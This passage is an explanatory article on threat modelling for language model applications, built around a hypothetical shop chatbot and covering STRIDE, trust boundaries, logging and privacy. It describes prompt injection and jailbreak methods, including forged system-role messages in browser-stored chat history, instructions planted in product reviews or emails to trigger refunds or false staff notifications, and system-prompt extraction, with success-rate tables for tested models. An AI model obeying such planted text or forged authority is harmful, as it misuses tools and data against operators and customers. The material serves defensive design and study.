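# Threat modelling methods for language model applications

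## What a threat model of a chatbot contains

A threat model is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it, and what its makers will do in response. It may be a long document or a whiteboard drawing with a list beside it. Threat modelling is the practice of producing this account before an attacker finds the problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by practitioners, describes the work as analysing representations of a system for security and privacy concerns. A representation can exist before the software does, and mistakes are easier to correct on paper than in a running product.

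Threat modelling comes from ordinary software and has more recently been applied to language model applications. Microsoft has had documented versions of it since 1999, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008). A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). A language model application is the whole product around such a model, including its interface, instructions, data sources, tools and logs, and a chatbot is the familiar example. According to Microsoft's 2026 advice on threat modelling for AI systems, the older practices need adjusting because the same input can lead to different outputs on different runs, and because conversation and instructions enter the system as a single stream, so a stranger's text can work as a command.

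### Four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant and former Microsoft engineer, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains that their wording is deliberate.

A team answers "What are we working on?" with a picture or description of the system. Early versions of the question said "you", as a visiting consultant would, and the change to "we" includes the people who build the system in the analysis. "Working on" replaced "building" because a team that examines everything it has built tends to reopen old decisions and slow down. This focus on current work is practical for a chatbot because a company that rents its model from a supplier cannot change how the supplier trained it, but can change what text goes into the model and what actions the output can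 trigger.

The question "What can go wrong?" does not use the word "threat", which specialists argue over, so that people without security training can answer it too. Lists of threat categories help a team answer it more thoroughly.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" allows for answers other than a fix. A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. If a chatbot might pay out refunds it should not, the company can cap the amount, remove the refund function, absorb the occasional loss, or insure against it. Decisions not to act also belong in the threat model, along with the reasons for them.

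Shostack's last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a nearly mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It now covers whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Manifesto's version asks for a "good enough" job, which is an easier standard for beginners. Of Shostack's questions, this one has the least developed methods for answering it. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, conceded that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, still found no agreed benchmark and no empirical validation in industry of methods for language model applications. A finished threat model is therefore good evidence that a team looked for problems, but much weaker evidence that it found the ones that matter.

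### The shop chatbot and its parts

A hypothetical online shop has a chatbot on its website that reads customers' messages, retrieves help pages and emails from the support mailbox, and looks up orders. It can also issue refunds of up to £20 by itself, while staff handle larger refunds.

The shop's product is an agent with a chat window, under the classification in a systematic review of threats to systems built on large language models (LLMs). *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) sorts such systems in operation into three kinds. In a chatbot, people type directly to the model, which may consult a database but has no tools. In an integrated application, other software writes the prompts on the user's behalf. In an agent, the model's output decides which actions to take, such as calling a tool or querying a database. The distinction matters for security because the key trait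 of a plain chatbot, according to the review, is that the user has full control over what the model receives. The shop's users lack that control because the model also receives emails from other people.

The application has eight parts. The interface is the chat window and the web server behind it, which also identifies the customer if they have logged in. The system prompt holds the instructions that the shop, as operator, gives the model before the customer writes anything. These cover tone, the returns policy, the refund limit and subjects to avoid. Conversation history is a stored copy of the exchange so far, which the application sends with each call because the model retains nothing between calls. Retrieval searches the help pages and the mailbox for passages relevant to the customer's question and copies them into the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation,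 or RAG.

The model turns all this text into new text. Tools are functions, here the order lookup and the refund, that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to them. Output handling is the code that checks and formats the model's output before it reaches a customer's screen or a tool. Logs record the messages, the tool calls and their results.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) instead divides the same product into five layers: user interface, application, model, infrastructure and data sources. A small shop typically writes the application layer itself and rents most of the rest. It should record which layers it rents in its threat model, because it has different ways to respond to weaknesses in those layers. If a rented model has a weakness, the shop can only change supplier or limit the damage.

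### One stream of text

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The application builds one sequence from the system prompt, descriptions of the two tools, the conversation so far, a help page on late deliveries, an email from the courier and the new message, in that order, and converts it into tokens. Everything the model receives at once is its context. If the model outputs a request for an order lookup, the software runs the lookup, appends the result to the sequence and calls the model again. By the second call, the context holds text from the shop's developers, the customer, whoever wrote the help page, the courier and the order database. Only some of these sources should give the model instructions.

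Older software has a reliable fix for this kind of mixture. A website searches a database by sending it a query in a language called SQL. If the site pastes a visitor's words straight into the query, they can act as commands, which makes possible an attack called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sets the command in advance and passes the visitor's words through a separate slot, which the database never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers against expecting a similar fix for language models. A language model only predicts the next token and has no separate slots for data and instructions.

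The reason is that attention, the operation through which each token's internal representation draws on those of other tokens, works the same way on all of them. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) says that, in place of a built-in distinction, models use position in the sequence, statistical patterns and chat templates. Chat templates are formatting conventions that mark each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These marks influence the model, and developers are right to use them, but they are still text or tokens in the same sequence. *LLMON* proposes training models on typed, uniquely identified blocks, so that an instruction runs only when an explicit call refers to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists such typed regions as a research direction and describes current delimiters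 and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary.

A mathematical result from June 2026 puts a limit on what can be done inside the model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and that the same token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. They then ask how well any procedure could tell, from the internal representation alone, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

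P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible procedure still errs 5 per cent of the time. The error reaches zero only if the two sets never overlap, and for raw embeddings they certainly do overlap, since developers and customers both use words such as "you" and "should".

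Pant and colleagues also argue that attention carries untrusted text into the same computation that decides, for example, whether to refuse a request or call a tool. They add that finite training cannot guarantee the same decision across the unlimited ways to encode one message. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention.

The result has three limits. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, rather than prove it, for the deeper layers of the model, where each token's representation already includes information from the surrounding tokens. They also show only that one particular property is unattainable, namely that decisions should depend on what untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. On their strictest reading, this property would not forbid the model to act on a plainly worded instruction in an email,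 because the instruction changes what the email means. Finally, the proof does not give an attack rate, since a model that errs once in a million contexts and one that errs in every third context both fall short of the guarantee.

The list of architectures that the theorem does not cover is useful to designers. It consists of models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models with hard limits on attention that keep untrusted text out of the computation behind decisions, and systems in which a policy engine outside the model makes the decisions. A small shop can build only the last of these. If ordinary code blocks every automatic refund above £20, no text in the context can raise the limit. If the limit is written only in the system prompt, the model processes it as tokens like the rest of the context, so other text may override it. The code enforces the limit but does not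 determine whether a particular £15 refund was deserved.

### Assets, flows and trust boundaries

Threat modellers usually record the answer to "What are we working on?" as a data flow diagram. In the notation that Hernan and colleagues describe, rectangles stand for people, services and servers outside the system, circles for processes, pairs of parallel lines for data stores, and arrows for the flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. Shostack (2026) says in *PHANTOM-B* that language models require no new symbols. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz would add a tag for "probabilistic" trust boundaries, which may be a helpful reminder but does not otherwise change the diagram.

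Hernan and colleagues also give rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram, and these work well for the shop. Data does not come from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs a writer and a reader. This rule leads the team to ask who can edit the help pages and whether anybody reads the logs. Data also never moves from a person's head to a disk without a process in between, so the diagram should include the mail server. Outside parties don't have to use the tools the designers gave them. A customer can write a script that sends requests directly to the web server, bypassing any check that exists only in the chat window.

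Microsoft advises teams to list what they are protecting before they draw anything. Its own list for AI systems goes beyond databases and passwords to include user safety, trust in the system's output, the integrity of instructions and contextual data, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Teams tend to protect the abstract items too little, although failures there do the most lasting damage. Microsoft also treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, because assumptions about trust build up unnoticed as software fetches, transforms and reuses text. *Complete AI threat modeling*, a companion design pattern from Microsoft, adds that the map should include memory, tool permissions and the points where a human must approve something. For the shop, this advice produces the following.

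| Asset | Data flows that touch it | Trust boundary to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' names, addresses and orders | Order database → lookup tool → context → reply | Between the model's output and the lookup tool: whose order may this conversation see? |
| Refund money | Model's output → refund tool → payment provider | Between the model's output and the refund tool; staff approval above £20 |
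| Integrity of instructions and context | System prompt, history, help pages, emails and tool results → prompt assembly → model | Prompt assembly, where outsiders' text joins the shop's own instructions |
| Accuracy of the help pages | Staff editors → help page store → retrieval | Between people who may edit the pages and everyone else |
| The support mailbox | Customers, couriers and strangers → mail server → mailbox → retrieval | Between the open internet and the mailbox, which anyone can write to |
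| Customers' safety and their trust in the answers | Model → output handling → customer's browser | Between the model's output and the customer's screen |
| A usable record of events | Every component → logs → staff | Between the running application and those who can read or alter its logs |
| Availability and the budget for model calls | Customer or script → interface → model | Between the public internet and the web server |

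The boundaries in the right-hand column differ in strength. A login protects the editing of help pages, and ordinary code can protect the tools if someone writes it. The lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model's output. Prompt assembly has no comparable protection. The shop can decide which text to admit and how to label it, but the model receives all the admitted text in a single stream. Emails from the mailbox enter directly at this weak point. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz assessed a test chatbot much like this one, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and took in customers' emails. When they mapped the system, they identified the emails entering the context as a critical route for attack.

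Microsoft also recommends deciding early what the system must never do. For the shop, two such rules might be never to show one customer another's order and never to refund more than the customer paid. Both are easy to write in code and to test. "Never mislead a customer" also belongs on the list, though it can't be enforced with a few lines of code.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

After drawing the system, the next step is to identify what can go wrong. For language models, the threats discussed most are prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in outside content, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training or instructions forbid.

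McHugh (2026) recounts in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that a team at the security company Preamble found prompt injection in 2022 and called it "command injection", and that the programmer Simon Willison independently introduced the current name. At first, the attacker was the user. With indirect injection, the user can be the victim, and the attack scales better because a single planted document can affect everyone whose application retrieves it.

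Sources disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. McHugh notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as distinct techniques that can assist each other, and Moia and colleagues observe that researchers often use the terms interchangeably. The definitions above overlap only partly, because a jailbreak is defined by what the model outputs and an injection by how input has changed the model's behaviour.

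A customer who gets the shop's chatbot to write abuse about a rival shop has carried out both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection can happen without a jailbreak. For example, an email in the support mailbox might contain an instruction that retrieval copies into another person's conversation, causing the model to request a £15 refund that nobody asked for. The rules allow £15 refunds and the model has produced no forbidden text, so a filter that looks for such text would not block the request. If a customer falsely reports a broken cup and gets a refund, the application has worked as its developers intended, but on false information. This is ordinary fraud, but it still belongs in the threat model because automatic refunds may make it easier to attempt.

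McHugh makes a related distinction within attacks between alignment bypass, which gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, and capability abuse, which steers it into using permissions it already has.

### STRIDE, in 1999 and now

A team that thinks only of injection and jailbreaks will miss other problems with the shop's chatbot, such as the unread logs and the unguarded lookup tool. Teams usually widen the search with STRIDE, a list of six categories of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

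Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE, a list of threat categories, in *The threats to our products*, published in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. They wanted every product team to use the list during design. Its third category was then "repudiability". The article stayed out of public view for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, which credits it as the first to structure the search for threats. Unlike earlier papers, which offered experts' conclusions, it gave non-experts a way to look for threats themselves. Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, reports that Microsoft had been asking its developers to brainstorm, and that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

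Kohnfelder and Garg also distinguished three terms that people often confuse. A threat is a possible event with an undesirable effect, a vulnerability is the characteristic that makes it possible, and an attack is an action that exploits the vulnerability. In the shop, one customer reading another's order is a threat. The vulnerability is a lookup tool that accepts any order number, and an attack is anything a person does to get a stranger's order number into the tool's input.

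Each category violates one property of a secure system. Spoofing violates authentication, which establishes who someone is. Tampering violates integrity, which means that only the right people change data, and only in appropriate ways. Repudiation violates non-repudiation, which means that nobody can perform an action and later credibly deny it. Information disclosure violates confidentiality, and denial of service violates availability. Elevation of privilege violates authorisation, the rules on what each user may do.

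A method called STRIDE per element applies the list to the diagram. Hernan and colleagues check outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. They check data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes for all six threats on the list. On the shop's diagram, the mailbox gets three checks and prompt assembly gets six, so the analyst has a finite list of questions to work through. The method cannot prove a system safe because, as Hernan and colleagues acknowledge, parts that are secure separately can become vulnerable when combined. Connecting a mailbox to a refund tool through a language model is a fair example.

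Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* cautions that the STRIDE categories overlap a good deal, since someone who gains elevated privileges can then tamper with data. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying about which label fits. That is sound advice within one team, where the aim is to find problems, but it works less well when different teams compare results or when a label determines who has to fix something.

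Language models have made the meanings of the STRIDE labels less settled. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack still applies STRIDE to the whole system and adds a newer list for the parts that involve a model. Others reinterpret the six STRIDE categories. The table compares the classic definitions, from Shostack's 2007 chart, with two of these reinterpretations.

| Category | Classic meaning | Moia and colleagues | Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
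|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating something or someone else | An attacker poses as a legitimate user, developer or administrator to gain access and misuse the model | Model impersonation: an attacker imitates a trusted model service to collect people's prompts |
| Tampering | Modifying data or code | An attacker alters training, fine-tuning or retrieval data, the model's inputs or outputs, or its environment, such as configuration files and permissions | Data or model poisoning: corruption that permanently changes how the model behaves |
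| Repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | An attacker escapes discovery because logging or authentication is absent or insufficient | Provenance loss: nobody can trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone without authority to see it | An attacker obtains sensitive training, fine-tuning or retrieval data through prompts or reverse engineering | Model inversion: repeated queries recover training data that the model has memorised |
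| Denial of service | Denying or degrading service to users | An attacker exhausts resources or floods the programming interface | Resource exhaustion: inputs that maximise energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining capabilities without proper authorisation | An attacker gains unauthorised control of the model or of system resources | Alignment bypass: getting past the model's safety guardrails |

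Moia and colleagues stay close to the 1999 categories and extend them to new kinds of data, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz replace each category with one failure typical of machine learning. The two readings nearly agree on denial of service. They differ on spoofing, where the attacker pretends to be a person in one and the model in the other. For tampering and information disclosure, the STRIDE-AI entries mainly cover the model and its training data, whereas Moia and colleagues also include the material that an application retrieves while running, which for the shop means the help pages and the mailbox.

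Definitions differ most for elevation of privilege. In 1999 it meant an unprivileged user gaining privileged access. One route Kohnfelder and Garg listed was getting a trusted process to run untrusted data as code, an early attack similar to prompt injection. Moia and colleagues still focus on control of the model or the system's resources. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz count any escape from the guardrails as elevation, even if the attacker gains only text. The definition a team uses affects how it classifies its findings. In their worked examples, Moia and colleagues classify a case where a model retrieves malicious web content and changes its behaviour as tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put indirect prompt injection under alignment bypass, which they treat as elevation of privilege.

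## Spoofing, tampering and repudiation: who spoke, what was changed and what can be proved

In a spoofing attack on a chatbot, an attacker may pose as a customer to deceive the application, as the operator to deceive the model, or as the model's supplier to deceive the shop. These threats need largely different defences, so a threat model should list them separately.

### Stolen sessions and keys

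When a customer logs in, the web server gives the browser a session token, a random string that the browser sends with each later request. The application treats whoever holds the token as the customer. Moia and colleagues list stolen tokens, stolen keys, intercepted connections and faulty login code as routes to impersonation. In the shop, the impostor crosses the boundary between the public internet and the web server, and the checks behind that boundary no longer help. The lookup tool correctly takes the customer's identity from the session, so it shows the impostor the real customer's orders.

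Ordinary web security measures protect against user impersonation: encrypted connections, sessions that expire, a second login factor and a fresh login before sensitive actions. Moia and colleagues rate the threat at 6.4 out of 10 on a standard severity scale when the model runs on a remote server. They lower the rating to 5.0 when the model runs on the user's own device, because the attacker then needs the device itself or malware on it.

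An attacker can also impersonate the shop to the model's supplier. The shop's software identifies itself with a secret key, and the supplier bills the shop for every call made with that key. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined plugins, the ready-made add-ons that small businesses use to put chatbots on their websites. One plugin, active on more than 130 sites, called the supplier directly from each visitor's browser and so exposed the site's key in plain text. Anyone who copied the key could use up the owner's credit. The plugin's developer had only partly fixed the problem even after a second notification. The key should be kept on the server and have a spending limit.

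### Text that claims authority

A customer can type a message pretending to be the shop's manager, and someone can email the support mailbox pretending to be head office. Users sometimes make the same claim through fictional role-play. The false claim enters when the application assembles the prompt, without anyone breaking a login.

Model makers have rules for this situation. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes giving each instruction an authority level and telling the model to prefer the higher level when instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to be wary of giving text in a user's turn more than a user's level of trust if the text claims to come from the operator and nothing verifies it. Requests for extra caution are an exception. If the supposed operator asks the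 chatbot not to swear, the model can comply without verifying the source, since it would do the same for any customer.

Such rules set how much a model should trust each source, but the model still has to identify the source. Authentication depends on evidence that an impostor cannot produce, such as a password that a server checks against its records or a signature made with a secret key. A model receives only text, and a customer can type anything the manager could type. A secret phrase in the system prompt would not solve this, because the model would have to check the phrase with the same prediction process that the attacker is trying to influence, and the phrase might leak.

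Role labels are better evidence, because the application adds them and the customer normally cannot, but models do not follow them reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained on identical passages wrapped in different role labels. Because only the labels differed, the probes learned how a label affects the model internally. In one model, when text that sounded like a user's request carried a tool-output label, the probes scored it as about 88 per cent user and 9 per cent tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes found the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they found the most. A model can therefore treat an email that sounds like a customer as having the customer's authority,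 whatever its label.

The shop has to establish identity outside the model. A manager who wants to approve a large refund should log in to the staff system, where ordinary code checks the account and grants the permission. For the mailbox, David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Since a stranger who emails the shop has no right to issue refunds, the software would switch off the refund tool whenever an outside email is in the context. The rule is easy to enforce but inconvenient, because lost-parcel conversations are the most likely to need both a courier's email and a refund. The shop could send those cases to staff.

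### Services posing as a trusted model

The shop rents its model and cannot see which model produces the replies. Moia and colleagues describe server spoofing, in which an attacker redirects traffic to a machine they control and reads or alters the data. An encrypted connection with a certificate check prevents most of this by confirming the server's name. The check does not cover which model the server runs, so a reseller with a valid certificate can substitute a cheaper one.

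In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this among "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting how they obtain it. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and audited three in depth. Of 24 endpoints, each sold as a particular model, 11 failed a fingerprint test that compares an endpoint's answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of questions correctly on a medical benchmark when accessed directly, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Scores for harmful output ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A shop buying from such a reseller could test its safeguards on one model and serve its customers with another.

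Zhang and colleagues say that a failed fingerprint check supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. Better-known suppliers can also serve something different from what they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the endpoints offering Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, deviated from the published version. It also notes that comparing a few answers does not reveal substitution, because the answers from an endpoint serving the advertised model vary too.

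Statistical tests avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions of answers. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sends 250 requests based on five probe questions and compares the replies with stored replies from a trusted endpoint. It detected most full substitutions across 240 pairs of models, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. An endpoint running the right model can also fail if its settings have changed, so a failure is grounds for questioning the supplier but not for accusing it. For a small shop, it is more practical to buy from the model's maker or a documented distributor and to record which version the shop is using.

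### Tampering with history and documents

Customers and strangers can also change what the model receives. The study by Kaya and colleagues is the most direct evidence of how often real chatbots allow this. The researchers examined 17 third-party chatbot plugins, seven for the website software WordPress and ten for any site. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in a web archive from August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025. Some of the chatbots no longer worked, and when the researchers visited 200 of the sites, 125 had one that answered. The study left out the more expensive products that larger companies use.

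The application has to store the conversation between calls to the model. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, kept it in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new message. None of the eight checked that the history had come back unchanged. A visitor could therefore alter the record of the chatbot's earlier replies and, with seven of the plugins, add messages labelled as system instructions. The tampering happens at the boundary between the internet and the web server, but it also lets the visitor pose as the operator, because the site's software passes the forged label to the model.

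Model makers train models to rank system messages above users' messages, and users' messages above tool output. A forged system message defeats this defence. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a single label gives hostile text the highest rank and puts the model in a situation its training did not cover. The forgery is more effective against models that obey system messages more reliably. On 300 live sites using the most popular plugin, asking for the chatbot's system prompt worked in 1 per cent of cases. With a forged system message it worked in 56 per cent, and with a forged chatbot message in 55 per cent.

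Fifteen plugins also offered tools that copy a website's text into the chatbot's reference material without separating the owner's text from reviews and comments by strangers. Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops at random among users of the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews on 41 of them, 36 displayed the reviews on product pages, and 13 of the chatbots repeated specific details from the reviews when asked. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss customers. Seven plugins gave retrieved text the system label, which carries the most authority. A planted review also lasts longer than a forged message, since it can affect every customer who asks about that product until someone deletes it.

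To measure the effect, the researchers built a simulated chatbot for a water-bottle shop and tested 11 models, running each combination of conditions ten times. The table gives average success rates when the system prompt told the model to stick to its role. In the first three columns, the first figure is for a message forged to look like the chatbot's own, and the second is for an ordinary customer message. In the last column, the attack text is in a product review; the first figure is for reviews added to the system prompt, and the second is for reviews labelled as tool output.

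| Models | Revealing the system prompt | Writing code, an off-topic task | Sending a false staff notification | Running a search planted in a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (five models) | 26% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 34% / 0% | 24% / 6% |
| Anthropic (three models) | 0% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 90% / 40% | 30% / 0% |
| Google (three models) | 97% / 0% | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |

On the first two tasks, every attack through an ordinary customer message failed, and most successful attacks depended on the plugin's poor handling of labels. Only OpenAI's models accepted additional system messages mid-conversation. Forged system messages of this kind succeeded in 60, 62 and 40 per cent of runs on the first three tasks, respectively.

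Stricter system prompts reduced off-topic coding but did not stop the models from misusing the notification tool. Averaged over all 11 models, forged chatbot messages led to this misuse in 48 per cent of runs with the weakest system prompt and 71 per cent with the strictest. The shop therefore can't rely on a strict prompt to protect its refund tool.

Models from the same maker differ widely, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's 40 per cent for ordinary messages in the notification test comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which failed all ten times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed twice. Claude Sonnet 4 never failed. But when the plugin added the planted review to the system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each followed it in nine of ten runs, and Haiku never did. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models follow system instructions more closely, including instructions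 that should not be there. When the review was labelled as tool output, neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor o4-mini ever followed it.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The percentages are not an upper limit either, because the researchers used simple attacks with little tuning. The missing check on message history, however, is a fault in ordinary code, which a newer model does not repair.

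The shop can also fix this flaw by ordinary means. It can store the conversation on its own server, or sign each message with a key that only the server holds, so that the server can detect altered messages. After Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, the developer of the most popular plugin moved message handling to the server by December. Another developer said that some customers' workflows relied on modifying messages, and added a warning to the logs instead. Most of the others either did not reply or had not acted.

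To protect its documents, the shop can restrict who edits its help pages, keep old versions and have a second person approve changes. It can keep reviews out of retrieval, or admit them only as tool output. Kaya and colleagues built a prototype that uses a language model to find the parts of a web page written by users. It found the right parts on three pages from each of ten shopping sites, with one false positive, at about five US cents a page. They also had a model rewrite the tool instructions to resist hijacking, which lowered attack success by 40 to 75 per cent. The support mailbox remains untrustworthy even with these controls because outsiders wrote most of what is in it, which is a reason to limit what the model can do after reading it.

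### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is tampering with the examples from which a model learns. A poisoned example changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and deleting the example afterwards does not change them back, whereas a planted review stops having an effect once the shop deletes it from the reference material. A poisoned model may also appear normal. Sophos, a security company, describes Trojan models that respond as expected to most prompts but differently to particular keywords introduced during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

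Moia and colleagues describe several ways to poison a language model. An outsider can publish misleading text where a model maker will collect it. An employee, or someone with an employee's password, can alter data the company already holds. Users can manipulate the ratings that a developer uses to improve the model. The review explains that poisoning is hard to catch because training sets are too large for anyone to read with care and nobody can test a finished model in every situation. The reviewers score severity at 5.4 for poisoned feedback and about 6 for altered data in storage, but these scores are judgements about hypothetical systems and do not measure how often poisoning happens.

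The shop rents its model, so most of this risk lies with the supplier, outside any boundary the shop controls. Two tempting features would bring the risk into the shop's own system. If the shop fine-tunes a model on old support conversations, customers will have written part of the training data. If it trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for each answer, a group of customers could teach the model wrong answers by rating them highly.

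The shop would use the same ordinary controls as for any valuable database. It would restrict who can add examples, record who added each one, and keep earlier versions of the data and the model so that it can restore them. It should also compare the new model with the old one on a fixed set of questions before customers use it, although this test could easily miss a hidden keyword. A small shop may do better to put its knowledge in help pages and let the model retrieve them, because a bad page is much easier to find and remove.

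### What a log must contain

Repudiation in the shop might involve a customer who denies asking for a refund, or an employee who denies editing a help page. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (2024) extends the category to denying that the model produced a particular output. For example, a customer might insist that the chatbot promised a free replacement, and the shop might deny it. Moia and colleagues add the case of an innocent user who cannot show that an impostor sent the messages. For a chatbot on a user's own device, they rate this threat at 5.6, compared with 3.8 for missing logs. Logs that record only an account name would make that user's position worse.

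With older software, an investigator can often reproduce a fault by entering the same input again. With a language model, the surrounding software usually picks each token partly at random, so a second run may not produce the refund. The help page may also have changed since, or the supplier may have updated the model. The shop therefore has to record events as they happen. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends logging prompts and context, attributing actions clearly and flagging cases where untrusted data influenced an output. David C suggests logging full inputs and outputs along with tool use, and watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts. For the shop, this means keeping four kinds of record.

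| Record | What it helps to establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The assembled context, with the source and role label of each passage | What the model received, including forged or planted text | The customer's conversation and other people's emails |
| The output, model version, supplier and settings | What the chatbot wrote and which model produced it | Any personal details repeated in the reply |
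| Tool calls, their inputs and results, and whether the code allowed them | What the application did, as opposed to what the model wrote | Orders, addresses and refunds |
| The session, the account and the method of login | On whose authority the application acted | A link between all this text and a named person |

The software should write the first record when it sends the context to the model. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, eight plugins accepted forged histories, and the logs they showed to site owners did not reveal the forgery. The logs displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had replaced or removed it. Of the 15 plugins that could pick up strangers' text from a website, only two logged which passages they had retrieved. With the other 13, an owner whose chatbot started promoting a rival's products would have seen an innocent question and a strange answer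 in the log, but not the review that led to the answer.

Even a complete log does not show why the model acted as it did. Suppose the context behind a disputed £15 refund contains a suspicious email. The shop can test whether the email caused the refund by running the stored context 100 times with the email and 100 times without it, on the same model version and with the refund tool disconnected. If the model requests a refund 40 times with the email and never without it, the email is very probably the cause. The comparison is weaker if the supplier has retired that version.

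The log also needs protection from the people it might incriminate. Moia and colleagues list tampering with logs among the threats, and note that anyone who controls a device can easily disable its logging. Staff who can edit help pages or issue refunds should not be able to alter the record of those actions. Even an intact log can't prove who acted, because it connects an action only to a session, and a stolen session looks the same as a real one. Requiring a fresh login or a confirmation through the customer's email address before each refund would provide stronger evidence.

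### The privacy cost of logs

A log that can prove more also reveals more about customers. A full record of every context would soon be the shop's largest collection of personal information, including names, addresses, complaints and anything else customers type into the chat, as well as emails from people who never used the chatbot. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that disclosed email addresses and past customer-service conversations, and the plugins had no built-in tools for filtering out such data. The shop should therefore keep its logs out of both retrieval and training, or one customer's complaint may appear in an answer to another customer.

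If the shop removes names and addresses before storing its records, it can no longer rerun exactly what the model received, and a crude filter might also remove the planted instruction. If it deletes records early, they may be gone when they are needed, because a planted document can do harm for months before anyone notices. The shop would also need these records to meet any duty to report incidents.

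The shop can resolve part of the conflict by treating each type of record differently. Help pages contain no customer data, so the log can refer to a numbered version that the shop keeps indefinitely. For an email, the log can store an identifier and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. If the shop later deletes the email, it can use the hash to check whether someone else's copy is genuine, but nobody can practically recreate the message from the hash unless the message was very short or predictable. Tool calls are compact and matter most in disputes about money, so the shop can keep them for as long as a customer may contest a refund. It can delete full conversations much sooner, except those marked for investigation after a failed tool call or a complaint. Few employees need to read full conversations, and the system can log each time someone does.

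## Information disclosure and denial of service: what leaks and what runs out

"The chatbot leaks customer data" is too vague a threat model entry to identify what needs repair. In the shop's application, information disclosure can have six sources, and each needs a different repair. For example, a phone number that the model memorised in training can still leak after retrieval permissions are tightened, and retraining the model won't fix retrieval code that fetches the wrong customer's email.

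| What leaks | Who might see it | Where the fix belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | Anyone who can send the model a message | The model, and the choice of training data |
| The system prompt and other hidden context | Any customer | The prompt itself, which should contain no secrets |
| Retrieved documents | A customer whose question resembles the document | Retrieval permissions |
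| Another customer's session | Whoever receives the wrong session's data | Ordinary web code, outside the model |
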